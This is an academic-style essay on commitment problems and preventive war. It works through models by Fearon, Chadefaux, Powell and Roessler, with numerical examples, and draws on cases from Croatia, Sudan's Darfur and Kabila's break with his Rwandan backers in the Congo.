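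A jump in the odds of winning can produce war. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river, where a state that holds its own bank can defend itself but a state that loses any of it faces rapid conquest. Suppose each state holds half the territory, δ is 0.9, and a war costs each of them 1. State 1 has the better army and would win with probability 0.65. It expects 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 from war and 5.0 from the present border, so it will fight unless state 2 gives it something across the river. State 2 expects 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 from war. If it gives up any of its bank, it keeps almost half the territory for one period and then loses everything, which is worth less than 0.5, so it fights instead. A permanent division of 0.60 to 0.40 would be worth 6.0 to state 1 and 4.0 to state 2, more than either expects from war, but state 2 could not trust state 1 to stop there.

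A war of this kind requires both a jump in military power, which the river creates here, and a state strong enough to want more than it has. If the two armies were equally good, state 1 would expect only 4.0 from fighting and would accept the existing border. Fearon uses this to repair the old argument that imbalances of power cause war. Critics had asked why the weaker state would not make concessions. Fearon answers that conceding territory such as the Golan Heights may greatly reduce the state's military power.

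Land or institutions that the rivals cannot divide have a similar effect. Any concession then has a minimum size, so it causes at least a small jump in power. Fearon found that a patient enough state will fight rather than make such a concession, however small.

The kind of jump in power Fearon describes leads to war only if the side that would be weakened still has a reasonable chance of winning. Giving up the Sudetenland in 1938 caused such a jump for Czechoslovakia, because many of its border fortifications stood there. Czechoslovakia gave up the region without fighting because Britain and France had made clear that they would not help and it expected to lose. Germany occupied Prague less than six months later.

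### Bargaining over power itself

In Fearon's model, concessions make the stronger state even stronger. But the rising side can also make concessions by giving up some of its future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why rising states do not do this whenever they face a preventive war. Although they cannot commit to using their strength with restraint, they can scrap the ships or withdraw the troops that would give them that strength.

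The sacrifice may be small. In the example with δ at 0.95, if side 1 destroys enough weapons that its chance of winning rises to 0.57 instead of 0.6, waiting is worth up to 11.34 to side 2, more than the 11.20 it expects from fighting. Side 1 would get 8.66 under that deal, nearly double the 4.80 it would get from a war.

Chadefaux proved a general version of this in a two-period model. If the rivals can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift causes war, but it must more than double the rising side's chance of winning. If they can also bargain over military resources, and can divide them finely, no shift causes war, however large or rapid. He concludes that a shift in power between two states cannot by itself explain war, and that a full explanation must include whatever kept them from negotiating over the shift.

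States have often bargained in this way. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the French navy to two thirds of the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones when its fleet was on course to overtake Britain's. Chadefaux also counts the first partition of Poland, in which Austria received territory to offset Russia's gains from Turkey, and the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German production of two materials needed for war under a common authority.

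It is hard to know how many wars these agreements prevented. Chadefaux argues that they are more common than they look, because states that expect a hostile reaction may hold back without negotiating. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since restraint that prevents a crisis looks much like a lack of interest in expanding. The agreements can also lapse. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

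Chadefaux described several conditions under which this kind of bargaining fails. Some sources of strength, such as knowledge, training and morale, are almost impossible to hand over. He thinks this is less serious than it sounds, because knowledge and morale win wars only in combination with material resources, which a state can give up. Capabilities may also come in large units. For example, a state may have no way to give up part of its first nuclear weapon, so it must concede either too much or too little.

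A harder case arises when wealth and power are the same thing. China could scrap ships to reassure its neighbours, but it could build more if its economy kept growing, and Chadefaux doubts that it would be willing to slow its growth. Fearon's model avoids war even though territory is both wealth and power, but Chadefaux shows that this depends on both states being equally patient. If the declining state cares more about the future, it will demand a large share of territory now to protect its later position. A rising state that cares mainly about the present will refuse, even though it could have recovered the loss once it grew stronger. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pair, but notes that nobody can directly observe how much states discount the future.

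Restraint is also riskier when there are third parties, because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against the others. Chadefaux's model leaves out alliances, which might solve this problem, but Iraq fits the model well. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how America would react to his refusal to admit inspectors. If so, admitting them might have reassured Washington, but it would also have revealed those weaknesses to Iran.

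The last obstacle is domestic politics. In 1930 an assassin shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after his government signed another naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason. Even a leader who survives such a deal cannot guarantee that a successor will keep it.

Chadefaux's model assumes that both sides can see what the rising side has given up. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme but got no benefit from doing so, because it did not convince the United States that the programme was over. Verifying that a state has scrapped battleships is much easier than verifying that it has abandoned a research programme.

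One dispute can combine several of these cases, as Iraq's did. The table lists what an observer would need to know to tell which apply.

| Kind of shift | Effect on the case for striking | What an observer would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A patient declining side may still strike, perhaps only once the shift speeds up | How far the rise will go, how long it will take, and how much the declining side cares about distant losses |
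| Chosen | If the investment is visible, the threat of a strike deters it; if it is hidden, strikes may hit targets that are building nothing | Whether the rival would detect the investment in time, and how cheap it expects a strike to be |
| Conceded | Small concessions replace war, unless the next one would bring a jump in power | How much each concession changes the odds of winning, and whether the stronger side would rather fight than accept the present division |
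| Negotiable | The declining side need not strike if its rival gives up enough future strength | Whether the rising side can give up strength visibly and for long enough, and what this would cost it at home and against other rivals |

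## The same problem between factions inside a state

The models of war between states treat each state as a single actor. But governments consist of people who can lose office, and a war that is bad for a country may be good for the faction that runs it. Powell modelled this case, and others have applied the same reasoning to fights inside a state over secession, taxes and election results.

### A war that keeps a faction in office

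Suppose that two factions, a and b, compete to run state 1. Faction a is in power and has to choose between a settlement with state 2 and a war. Powell keeps p and d, state 1's chance of winning a war and the fraction of the prize that the war would destroy, and adds three quantities:

- λ is the fraction of the state's resources that the faction in power has to leave to the other. It is less than half, and just enough to keep the other faction from launching a coup or a civil war.
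- r is the probability that a keeps power if there is no war.
- r′ is the probability that a keeps power if the state goes to war and wins. If the state loses, both factions get nothing.

If a accepts a settlement that gives state 1 a share x, it will have 1 − λ of that share if it keeps power and λ if it does not. It can therefore expect

[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ]x

from the settlement, and from war it can expect

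p(1 − d)[r′(1 − λ) + (1 − r′)λ]

State 2 will concede at most p(1 − d) + d, the top of the bargaining range. Faction a prefers war even to this, so no deal is possible, when

d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] < p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ)

The left side is a's expected share of what the war would destroy, and the right side is what a gains from a better chance of keeping office.

Let p be 0.6, d 0.1, λ 0.2 and r 0.4, so a will probably lose power under peace. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. If winning a war would raise a's chance of keeping power, r′, to 0.9, the right side is 0.54 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.162, and a goes to war whatever state 2 offers. If winning would raise r′ only to 0.5, the right side is 0.54 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.032, and a would accept a good enough settlement. War becomes unavoidable once r′ is above about 0.54.

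Peace favours faction b, but faction a attacks state 2, which has done nothing to threaten a's hold on office. With r′ at 0.9, the best settlement is worth 0.28 to a and 0.36 to b, while war is worth 0.40 to a and 0.14 to b. Faction b could give a the 0.12 it would lose by settling and still be much better off than in a war. But the 0.12 would have to come out of what b gains by taking office, and once in office b would have no reason to leave faction a more than a fifth.

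The danger depends heavily on how much a faction loses when it loses office. If the faction out of power received 0.42 of the state's resources instead of 0.2, a would accept a settlement even with r′ at 0.9. Powell notes that his inefficiency condition fits this model only roughly, because the model has a single period and three players. The reasoning is the same because, by making peace, a would let b gain more than the peace saves.

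Parties can also protect themselves against a successor without a war. De Figueiredo, whose model Powell analyses, asked why elected officials impose rigid procedures that make their own programmes less effective. Suppose one of two parties holds office only a fifth of the time. Each party gets 1 in a year when only its own policy is in force, 0.7 when both policies are, and nothing when only its rival's is. If each left the other's policy alone, both would average about 0.7. But the stronger party can average 0.8 if both keep repealing each other's policies, and the weaker party is in office too rarely to deter it by retaliating. The weaker party therefore uses rigid procedures to lock its policy in when it wins. Even if these reduce the policy's value by a tenth, the party gets at least 0.63 a year instead of an average of 0.2.

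De Figueiredo found support for this by looking at when American states adopted line-item vetoes and administrative procedure acts, which both help a legislature's current majority protect its policies. Adopting them is also preventive action, though it is legal and fairly harmless.

### Minorities in new states

Fearon argued in 1998 that a minority in a newly independent state may rebel early because the majority's promises will be less credible once the majority controls an army. *Commitment Problems* (2019), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simple model of a large group and a small one.

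Suppose the two groups dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 in a war, whoever wins. The minority would win a war now with probability 0.4, but only with probability 0.2 once the majority has organised the new state. A war now would give the minority an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the majority 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both would prefer to divide the prize 0.4 to 0.6. But if the minority accepts this division, the majority can later cut its share to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the minority will do no better by fighting. The minority attacks now because the majority cannot credibly promise to keep to the original division.

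In this model, even the smallest fall in the minority's chance of winning leads to war, because the majority offers nothing in advance and only the minimum later. The slides are therefore more useful for understanding how the problem arises than for judging how large a shift in power it takes to cause it.

In *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements*, Wantchekon (2000) describes the same fear before a first election. The minority fears that the majority party may be very cooperative before the vote and turn repressive once it controls the army and police. Wantchekon and the Chicago slides both call the resulting war preemptive, though the minority's motive is preventive. In South Africa, the parties reduced the danger before the 1994 election partly by placing the armed forces under joint control.

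Croatia is a standard example. Serbs made up 12 percent of its population in 1991, according to *The Thorny Issue of Ethnic Autonomy in Croatia* (Caspersen 2003). The nationalist Croatian Democratic Community, led by Franjo Tuđman, won the election of spring 1990, and many Serbs then lost their jobs or had to sign loyalty oaths. The constitution had recognised the Serbs as one of Croatia's constituent peoples, but in July parliament amended it to describe Croatia as the national state of the Croatian people. The amendments also ended the two-thirds majority requirement for decisions on relations between ethnic groups. A new constitution promised cultural autonomy that December, but parliament had already removed one protection within months of taking office and could presumably remove this one too.

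The Serbs also had reason to think that time was against them. Kalyvas and Sambanis (2016) write in *Bosnia's Civil War* that the Yugoslav federal army should have deterred escalation, but Serbs dominated it, so it became available to Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia. An independent Croatia would build its own army and want the federal army to leave. Local Serb militias put up roadblocks in August 1990, ten months before Croatia declared independence, and full-scale war followed in August 1991.

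However, the Croatian Serbs did not act as a single group weighing its prospects. In 1990 most of them voted for the reformed communists instead of the Serb Democratic Party. That party's leader, Jovan Rašković, negotiated with Tuđman over cultural autonomy. His rival Milan Babić, the mayor of Knin, wanted territorial autonomy and later rejected even that. When Babić challenged Rašković in February 1991, 38 of the party's 42 main board members backed Rašković.

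Babić then founded his own party with support from Slobodan Milošević's government in Belgrade. Caspersen describes how the Belgrade media attacked Serb leaders willing to negotiate, while Belgrade became more involved in arming the militants around Knin. The region where the Serb Democratic Party had won its seats held only about a quarter of Croatia's Serbs, so a rebellion there could not have protected most of them. Fear of a Croatian army does not explain why the hard-liners prevailed over leaders their own party preferred.

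*A bargaining theory of minority demands* argues that minorities in the former Yugoslavia made more radical demands, often without any clear economic or security reason, when they expected support from a powerful outside state. That fits Babić's rise better than Fearon's argument does. But outside support alone does not explain why the two sides fought instead of agreeing on terms that reflected it. *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2003) reports that weak ethnic groups rebel about as often as strong ones, and argues that a group's strength, including the outside help it can expect, should affect how the state treats it but not whether it rebels. The same result follows from the bargaining range, since greater strength moves the range without closing it.

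Belgrade's support could still have created a commitment problem if the Serbs expected it to fade. Another possibility, based on Powell's faction model, is that Milošević gained at home from conflict, however much it harmed the Serbs in Croatia. A summary of de Figueiredo and Weingast's *The Rationality of Fear* on adambrown.info gives a similar explanation, tracing ethnic violence to leaders with a weak hold on power, frightened citizens, and uncertainty about who is causing the trouble. Milošević told Serbs that the Croatian government was hostile to them, and its actions in 1990 made this easier to believe. Croatia therefore shows that a minority can have good reason to distrust a new majority's promises, but it is weak evidence that this distrust alone led to war.

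### The vote and the coup

In Croatia the expected shift was permanent, but a faction may also face a brief opportunity. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon compares his 1998 explanation of ethnic wars with an explanation of revolutions and coups by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. In their models, published in 2000 and 2001, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of the state, and the group in control sets the tax rate.

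In normal years the group out of power is too weak to do anything about this. In a bad year, such as one with a deep recession, the poor can start a revolution if the rich are in power, or the rich can stage a coup if the poor are.

Suppose the rich are in power and a bad year brings a threat of revolution. The rich would like to prevent one by promising to share their wealth for years to come. But the poor know that the threat will disappear when normal times return, and that the rich will then have no reason to keep sharing. Because the rich will regain their strength, the poor may have to revolt at once. The rich can avoid this by extending the vote. Most voters will then be poor, so the poor will control future taxes and no longer have to rely on a promise.

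The rich give up some of their strength when they extend the vote, like the rising states that scrapped warships in Chadefaux's examples. But they can still stage a coup, so the reform creates a new commitment problem in the opposite direction. In the next bad year, the poor are the rising side and the rich may try to seize power. The poor would like to promise low taxes, but they will have little reason to keep taxes low once the crisis is over.

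For example, suppose that the rich pay 10 a year in extra taxes under democracy. A coup would save them 50 over several years, including this year's 10, but would cost them 30 in lost income, so they would gain 20. The poor can offer the rich only 10 this year, by cancelling the tax, because they cannot set a tax rate below zero. If they could commit to cancelling the tax for three years, the rich would gain 30 without a coup and would not stage one, and the poor would give up 30 instead of 50. But the rich do not expect the concession to last beyond the crisis, so they stage the coup.

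Powell shows that this is another case of his inefficiency condition. When it holds, the rich repeatedly give up power in one crisis and seize it back in another.

Fearon used the same structure to explain some long secessionist wars. The rising side is a central government that is usually strong but occasionally weak, perhaps after a political crisis. It would gladly give a rebellious region autonomy while it is weak, but it will want to take that autonomy back once it recovers. Both sides would prefer lasting autonomy to war, but the rebels fight now because they expect the government to recover. Even though war could end in independence, defeat or stalemate, it may be worth more to them than a year of full control over the region.

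Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rich and poor each act as a bloc, and that a revolution permanently settles the conflict between them. Fearon (2006) raises a different objection in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, that their models do not explain elections. The rich could reassure the poor just as well by permanently handing power to a dictator with the median income, who would choose the same tax rate as the voters. Anything elections add must therefore be something other than a particular tax rate.

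### Why election losers usually accept defeat

Parties that lose elections rarely start a fight, even when losing will make them weaker. The political scientist Adam Przeworski offered one explanation in 1991. Without an outside enforcer, democracy has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party must prefer complying to trying to take power by force. He argued that parties may comply out of self-interest, because a party that loses today may win next time.

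Fearon turned this into a short calculation. Suppose two parties hold an election in every period, and the winner gets everything the government has to give. A party wins each election with probability e. It would win a fight for permanent control with probability p, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of what the government has to give from then on. Both parties prefer elections to fighting if

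p(1 − d) < e < p(1 − d) + d

This is the bargaining range, with a party's chance of winning elections in place of its share of a territory. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, democracy can survive as long as the party's chance of winning elections is between 0.48 and 0.68. Suppose instead that a rich party controls the army, so that p is 0.8, but has only a 0.3 chance of winning an election. It would need a chance of at least 0.64 to prefer democracy, so it stages a coup.

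The calculation applies even when no one's strength changes. The rich party in this example is not declining, but it could take far more by force than it can expect to win in elections. Its opponents could in principle make up the difference by sharing what they win.

Fearon is not satisfied with this account either, because its elections amount to an elaborate coin toss. Parties that dislike risk would do better to let one of them govern permanently and divide the benefits, with the threat of a fight if anyone breaks the deal. Przeworski later replied that no agreement can cover every issue a government will face, so the parties take turns deciding the rest. This may explain why parties want to alternate in office, but not why they let millions of voters decide whose turn it is.

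In Fearon's own explanation, elections make it easier to punish a ruler. He models a ruler who decides each year how much to give each citizen and how much to keep. Citizens can protest, but protesting is a burden and removes the ruler only if enough of them join in. If citizens know only how the ruler has treated them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, they can't tell whether enough others have a reason to protest, so the ruler keeps everything.

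When elections are scheduled, everyone sees at once if the ruler cancels or openly rigs one, and everyone knows that the others have seen it. Election results also pool what citizens know separately about how well the ruler has governed. This matters because a citizen who has had a bad year often cannot tell whether the ruler was stealing or the harvest was poor. Without elections, citizens would sometimes have to rebel against an honest ruler to keep rulers honest in general. With elections, they can vote a ruler out and rebel only if the ruler refuses to leave. The threat of rebellion is usually enough to make the ruler go, so they rarely have to carry it out.

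The most dangerous case is a defeated government that still commands the army. In another draft of this work, Fearon finds that such a government may prefer to fight because the winner's promises to compensate it may not be credible. Stepping down hands the army to the winner, which is a large and sudden shift in power. A defeated government has more reason to leave quietly if it can realistically hope to return to office. Fearon finds that parties that can return may make democracy self-enforcing again, although voters then have less control over them.

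### When a loser reasons like a declining state

Election losers therefore have two reasons to accept defeat. They expect another chance to win, and they expect that someone could punish the winner for denying them that chance. Powell's and Fearon's models together imply that the second reason matters more, although neither writer puts it this way.

Suppose two parties are equally strong, so e and p are both 0.5, and d is 0.2. A period now lasts from one election to the next, and δ is 0.9. A party that has just lost gets nothing this term, but it accepts defeat because waiting for later elections is worth 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5 to it, while fighting now is worth 4.0.

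The winner will hold the next election if the loser is still equally strong by then. If the winner tried to cancel it, the loser would fight, and the winner would get 4.0 from the fight instead of the 5.0 it could expect from holding the election.

Now suppose the winner will use its term to replace army commanders, police chiefs and judges, so that the loser's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. By the next election, the winner will be able to secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in every period by force, worth 7.2 in total, and will have no reason to risk a vote. Even if the winner gives up all of this term's benefits, it can credibly promise the loser at most 0.28 in each later period. That offer is worth 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 to the loser, less than the 4.0 it can expect from fighting now, so it fights for the same reason a declining state does.

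An election loser therefore reasons like a declining state when it no longer expects anyone to be able to punish the winner for cancelling or rigging the next election. A party that expects to lose the next few elections but stay strong can agree with the winner on a share of the benefits and fight later if the winner breaks the agreement. Distrust of the winner's intentions is not enough, because a winner who would like to cancel elections may not dare to. The loss of strength also has to be large. If the loser's chance of winning a fight fell only to 0.2, the winner's best credible offer would be worth 4.24, and the two could still avoid a fight.

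In Fearon's account the public punishes a government that cancels elections, so even a losing party with no soldiers has reason to wait for the next election if it believes that enough people would protest against a cancellation. Fearon thinks that subtle or piecemeal fraud is harder to deter than open cancellation, because there is no single act that everyone can take as the signal to protest. Opposition parties and other organisations can help by detecting fraud and announcing it. A winner who silences them can therefore weaken the threat of punishment long before the next election, and a loser who sees this has more reason to act early.

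## The coup–civil war trap

Election losers can often wait for the next vote, but rulers who took power by force, and the allies who helped them, usually can't count on another vote if they lose power. In much of sub-Saharan Africa after independence, governments changed hands through coups and rebellions, and some new rulers then expelled the groups that had helped them win. This seems strange, because the expelled groups had soldiers, followers and a new grievance.

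A ruler who keeps a rival group in the government gives it the means to stage a coup, but a ruler who shuts it out raises the risk that it will start a civil war. In *The Enemy Within*, the political scientist Roessler (2011) traced this choice to a commitment problem among the ruler's allies. Roessler (2016) called the dilemma the coup–civil war trap in *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*.

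### How allies become enemies

Suppose two allies have just overthrown a government. One becomes president and the other commands the army, and each has officers who owe their posts to him. Both would be better off in a lasting partnership than in a fight. But neither can prove that he will never force the other out, and no court or parliament is strong enough to stop either of them.

Each therefore takes precautions by putting relatives, old comrades and members of his own ethnic group into the presidential guard, the intelligence service and the units near the capital. He may want only to protect himself, but a man planning a coup would make the same appointments. Hendrix writes in a review of the book that building these networks threatens the other members of the coalition and gives them a reason to strike first.

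Roessler often calls such a strike preemptive, even when the ruler acts preventively because his partner's network is outgrowing his own. The two motives are hard to separate among allies who share a capital, because a president and a general can each arrest the other within an afternoon. In Robert Powell's terms, such a quarrel can combine an expected shift in power (Δ) with a large first-strike advantage (f).

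Sometimes a ruler's rivals move first. Roessler's doctoral dissertation, *Risking War* (2007), describes one such case in Chad. Hissène Habré had captured the capital in 1982 with the help of commanders from the Zaghawa ethnic group, among them Idriss Déby. In late 1988 Habré made peace with another faction and brought it into his government, which upset the balance in the cabinet and helped turn Déby against him. Déby and a fellow commander tried to overthrow Habré the following April. When they failed, Habré purged the Zaghawa from his government, and thousands of them fled to Darfur, in western Sudan. Déby raised an army there and took the Chadian capital in December 1990.

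A ruler who uncovers a plot does not know whom to dismiss, because disloyal officers take care to look loyal. Roessler argues that rulers often use ethnicity as a shortcut and exclude everyone from the suspects' ethnic group. Such a purge removes many people who had no part in any plot and gives them a reason to join one.

### Why the excluded group can rebel

A purge makes a coup harder by cutting the rival off from the palace and the barracks, but it leaves the rival with the same followers, military experience and home region. In a state with few officials outside the capital, the government may also have depended on the rival to control that region. Local leaders with a stake in the government report on what is happening and persuade their communities not to support rebels. When the ruler excludes them, he loses both the information and the influence, while giving their communities more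 reason to rebel.

His army may also be poorly prepared. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Jonathan Powell (2014) argues that African leaders who fear a coup have built up the forces that guard against one and paid less attention to the regular army, which has to fight rebels. (He is not the Robert Powell of the inefficiency condition.) If so, a ruler can weaken himself against a rebellion even if he excludes no one from power.

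Some rulers accept a higher risk of civil war in exchange for a lower risk of a coup, because a rebellion usually starts far from the capital and gives them time to respond, while a coup can be over before they know it has begun.

### A ruler's choice

A simple calculation shows when excluding a rival is worth the risk. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Roessler.

Suppose that control of the government is worth 1, and that a ruler who loses it gets nothing. To share power, the ruler has to give the rival 30 percent of the benefits and accept a 25 percent risk of a coup. Sharing is then worth

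0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525

If the ruler excludes the rival, he keeps everything unless there is a rebellion. The rival rebels with probability 0.6. A rebellion destroys 30 percent of what the government is worth and succeeds 30 percent of the time, so exclusion is worth

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.694

The ruler therefore excludes the rival, even though he knows that this will probably cause a civil war.

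After exclusion, the rival can expect only 0.6 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.126 of the benefits, and war destroys 0.18 on average. If the rival could rule out a coup, both sides would gain from any division that left the ruler between 0.694 and 0.874. But the rival cannot rule one out, and with a coup risk of 25 percent, the ruler would have to keep more than 0.925 for sharing to be worthwhile. That would leave the rival less than 0.075, giving it even more reason to stage a coup.

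Now suppose that the rival is strong. If the ruler excludes it, it rebels with probability 0.9, the war destroys 40 percent of what the government is worth, and the rebels win 60 percent of the time. Exclusion is then worth only

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.316

Sharing is still worth 0.525 if the coup risk stays the same, so the ruler shares. A strong rival might also be better placed to stage a coup, but the ruler would do better by excluding the rival only if the coup risk exceeded 55 percent.

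### Evidence from African governments

For his 2011 study, Roessler combined the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which records which ethnic groups have access to central government power, with his own data on the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions in Africa. This let him compare the risk of coups with the risk of civil war, instead of looking at civil wars alone.

He found that exclusion replaces the risk of a coup with the risk of a civil war. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their co-conspirators, the allies who had helped them take power, than other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

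That last figure is a ratio, so estimating how often purges lead to war also requires knowing how often groups in power rebel. If 2 in 1,000 of them rebelled each year, the rate after a purge would be 32 in 1,000 a year, and about 9 percent of purged groups would rebel within three years. If the starting rate were 2 in 100, about 69 percent would. Rebellion by groups in power is presumably rare, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. The comparison also does not show that former allies rebel sixteen times as often as other excluded groups.

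Sharing power appears to affect the risk of coups less than the risk of civil war. Using Roessler's later data on African groups since 1945, the political scientist Jack Paine calculated that groups with cabinet posts or similar positions were 2.2 times more likely than excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. He also found conflict in 30 percent of years under authoritarian regimes that excluded at least a quarter of the population on ethnic lines, compared with 15 percent under broader-based ones. Those percentages count every year of a conflict, so they do not provide the missing rate at which new rebellions begin.

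Roessler had tested a related claim in his dissertation, using data on 40 African countries from independence to 1999. He found that the risk of a new civil war rose significantly in the five years after a failed coup or similar crisis. This finding supports the sequence he describes, although a government weak enough to face a coup attempt may have been more likely to face a rebellion anyway.

### Do rulers exclude the groups that would have rebelled anyway?

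Rulers do not choose at random whom to exclude, which could bias all these comparisons. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, shows that the bias could run in either direction. If governments mainly bring in the groups they fear, the included groups will be unusually dangerous, and sharing power will look less peaceful than it is. If they mainly shut those groups out, as rulers do in Roessler's account, exclusion will look more dangerous than it is, so his results may exaggerate its effect.

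In Wucherpfennig's model, a government either gives a group a fixed share of power or excludes it, and the group then accepts this or fights. The group's chance of winning is p, and c is the losses it would suffer from fighting. An excluded group fights if p is greater than c. A group with a share fights if p − c is greater than the value of that share, which is lower if the government may take it back.

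If c is 0.1 and the share is worth 0.2, groups with a p below 0.1 stay peaceful even when the government excludes them. Groups with a p above 0.3 fight even when the government shares power, so sharing prevents war only with groups whose p is between 0.1 and 0.3. If a group trusts the government so little that the share is worth only 0.1 to it, sharing works only for a p between 0.1 and 0.2.

He then estimated the government's choice and the group's response together, using data on ethnic groups around the world. Governments did use power sharing strategically, but sharing power still reduced civil conflict on average. This is good evidence that exclusion raises the risk of civil war.

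The evidence supports the figure of sixteen less strongly. A ruler usually purges an ally after a serious quarrel, which might have led to violence even if the ally had stayed in the government. Roessler can reply that this violence would more likely have been a coup, since a faction with troops in the capital has no need to start a rebellion in the provinces. That reply defends the claim that a purge lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. Even so, part of the increase in rebellions after a purge probably comes from the quarrel.

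Excluding a rival may not end the risk of a coup. According to Sudduth's *Who punishes the leader*, leaders fighting a civil war face threats from inside their own regimes as well as from the rebels. This is compatible with Roessler's argument, because the danger may now come from the ruler's own officers, who blame him for the war, rather than from the group he excluded. But it makes exclusion less attractive. In the first version of the example, if a rebellion also brought a 20 percent risk of losing power to such a coup, exclusion would be worth 0.635 instead of 0.694. The ruler would still exclude the rival unless the coup risk rose above about 57 percent.

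### Sudan and Darfur

Roessler's fullest case is Sudan, where he conducted hundreds of interviews in 2005 and 2006. The National Islamic Front took power there in a 1989 coup. Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, became president, while Hassan al-Turabi led the Islamic movement behind the coup. To hide the movement's role, the new rulers imprisoned Turabi and other Islamist leaders for a time. Turabi's deputy, Ali Osman Taha, ran security and finance from day to day and grew close to the officers. After his release, Turabi kept trying to direct state policy without holding a government post. A senior member of the movement told Roessler that its leader had been very powerful, "but we also had a state on our hands".

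In 1995 a group inside Sudanese security helped organise an attempt to assassinate the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak. According to Roessler's sources, neither Bashir nor Turabi knew about it. The two men responded by trying to break up the group, and its members concluded that they had to get rid of Turabi before he moved against them again.

Turabi then set out to weaken the presidency. He secured a new constitution in 1998, and in October 1999 about 10,000 party delegates backed further amendments that would have introduced direct elections for governors and a prime minister answerable to parliament. Turabi said the reforms would open up the political system, but a party member told Roessler that Bashir saw them as "a threat to his personal power". On 12 December 1999, two days before the vote in parliament was due, Bashir suspended parliament and declared a state of emergency.

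This case fits the definition of preventive action unusually well. Bashir was strong in the army and the security services, but he expected to lose much of his authority on a known date. Turabi could have promised to leave him some influence, but once the amendments passed, Turabi's supporters in parliament would have had little reason to honour the promise.

By May 2000 Turabi had formed his own party, and Bashir's allies were trying to work out where loyalties inside the government lay. Because many prominent Zaghawa Islamists had sided with Turabi, Bashir's allies came to suspect the Zaghawa as a group. They removed Zaghawa from the army, police and security services or transferred them out of Darfur, even though some had stayed with Bashir. The director of a government-financed think tank, who had signed a memorandum against Turabi, later told Roessler that the government had "overestimated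 the threat of Turabi".

The government now relied more heavily on Arab camel-herding groups in Darfur, and it did little to stop their militias from attacking farms and villages. Young men from the Fur and Zaghawa formed self-defence forces, which merged in 2001 to form the Sudan Liberation Army. In April 2003 the rebels surprised the government by attacking the airport at El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. The government responded with a scorched-earth campaign that devastated the region.

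Roessler compares this with a 1991 rebellion, when Daoud Bolad, a Fur who had once been a leading Islamist, brought a rebel force into Darfur from the south. The government still had supporters in most of Darfur's ethnic groups. They supplied information and helped keep their communities from joining Bolad, and the government defeated him quickly. Ten years later, much of the government's information came from northern officials and from Arab intermediaries who wanted weapons, and they told it that force could crush the rebels within weeks. It was also reluctant to negotiate because it feared talks would help Turabi return.

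The comparison is useful because the government and the region were the same, but other conditions differed. Bolad's force had about 1,000 soldiers from the Dinka (a southern people) and a small group of Fur. It arrived after the government had collected tens of thousands of weapons in Darfur. The later rebel movement formed locally after repeated militia attacks, so it would have found recruits more easily regardless of what the government knew about it.

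Some of the Fur organisers had wanted to continue Bolad's struggle since the early 1990s, so the first rebels were not simply Turabi's purged followers. The government had also started to favour Arab groups before the split, giving them land and administrative powers in the 1990s at the expense of the Fur and the Masalit, another non-Arab group. Sudan therefore supports the claim that exclusion left the government unable to contain a rebellion more than the claim that purged allies started one.

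Darfur's distance from the capital protected the government until May 2008. That month, another Darfur rebel group, the Justice and Equality Movement, attacked Omdurman and Khartoum with up to 3,000 fighters, according to The Himalayan Times' *New fears for Sudan as coup fails*. The attack failed, but it posed the kind of threat to Bashir's capital that the purges were supposed to remove.

Sudan also shows why it is hard to measure who shares power. For years Turabi had more influence than most ministers, so a list of offices would have missed him. Data on ethnic groups can reduce this problem by recording who has influence in practice, which is partly why Wucherpfennig chose his data. But the coders still have to judge whether a minister speaks for a group or merely belongs to it. Researchers who treat the Zaghawa as one actor will overlook those who stayed with Bashir, the same mistake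 his security officials made.

### Kabila and his Rwandan backers

The allies in the Congo came from different countries. Between late 1996 and May 1997, a rebel coalition marched more than 1,500 kilometres across the country and overthrew its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko. Laurent-Désiré Kabila, the coalition's nominal leader, became president. James Kabarebe, the Rwandan officer who had directed the campaign, became chief of staff of the Congolese army.

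In *Why Comrades Go to War*, Roessler and Harry Verhoeven describe how this partnership ended. Wondo Omanyundu (2017) reprinted an extract in *How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa’s Deadliest War*. By mid-1998 the two men were arguing over how to restructure the army and how to stop rebels from crossing into Rwanda, and guards were checking for weapons even at cabinet meetings. Kabila dismissed Kabarebe in July and then left for Cuba. While he was away, rumours spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane on its return.

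Kabila cut his visit short. On 27 July, Kabarebe came to the palace to talk to him and brought heavily armed guards, which must have worried Kabila. Near midnight, state television announced that Kabila had ended the Rwandan military presence and that foreign troops had 48 hours to leave. Only a few close advisers had known about the decision. African Arguments' *Africa’s Great War Internal Dynamics* (2011) calls it "a hasty move designed to catch the Rwandans off-guard".

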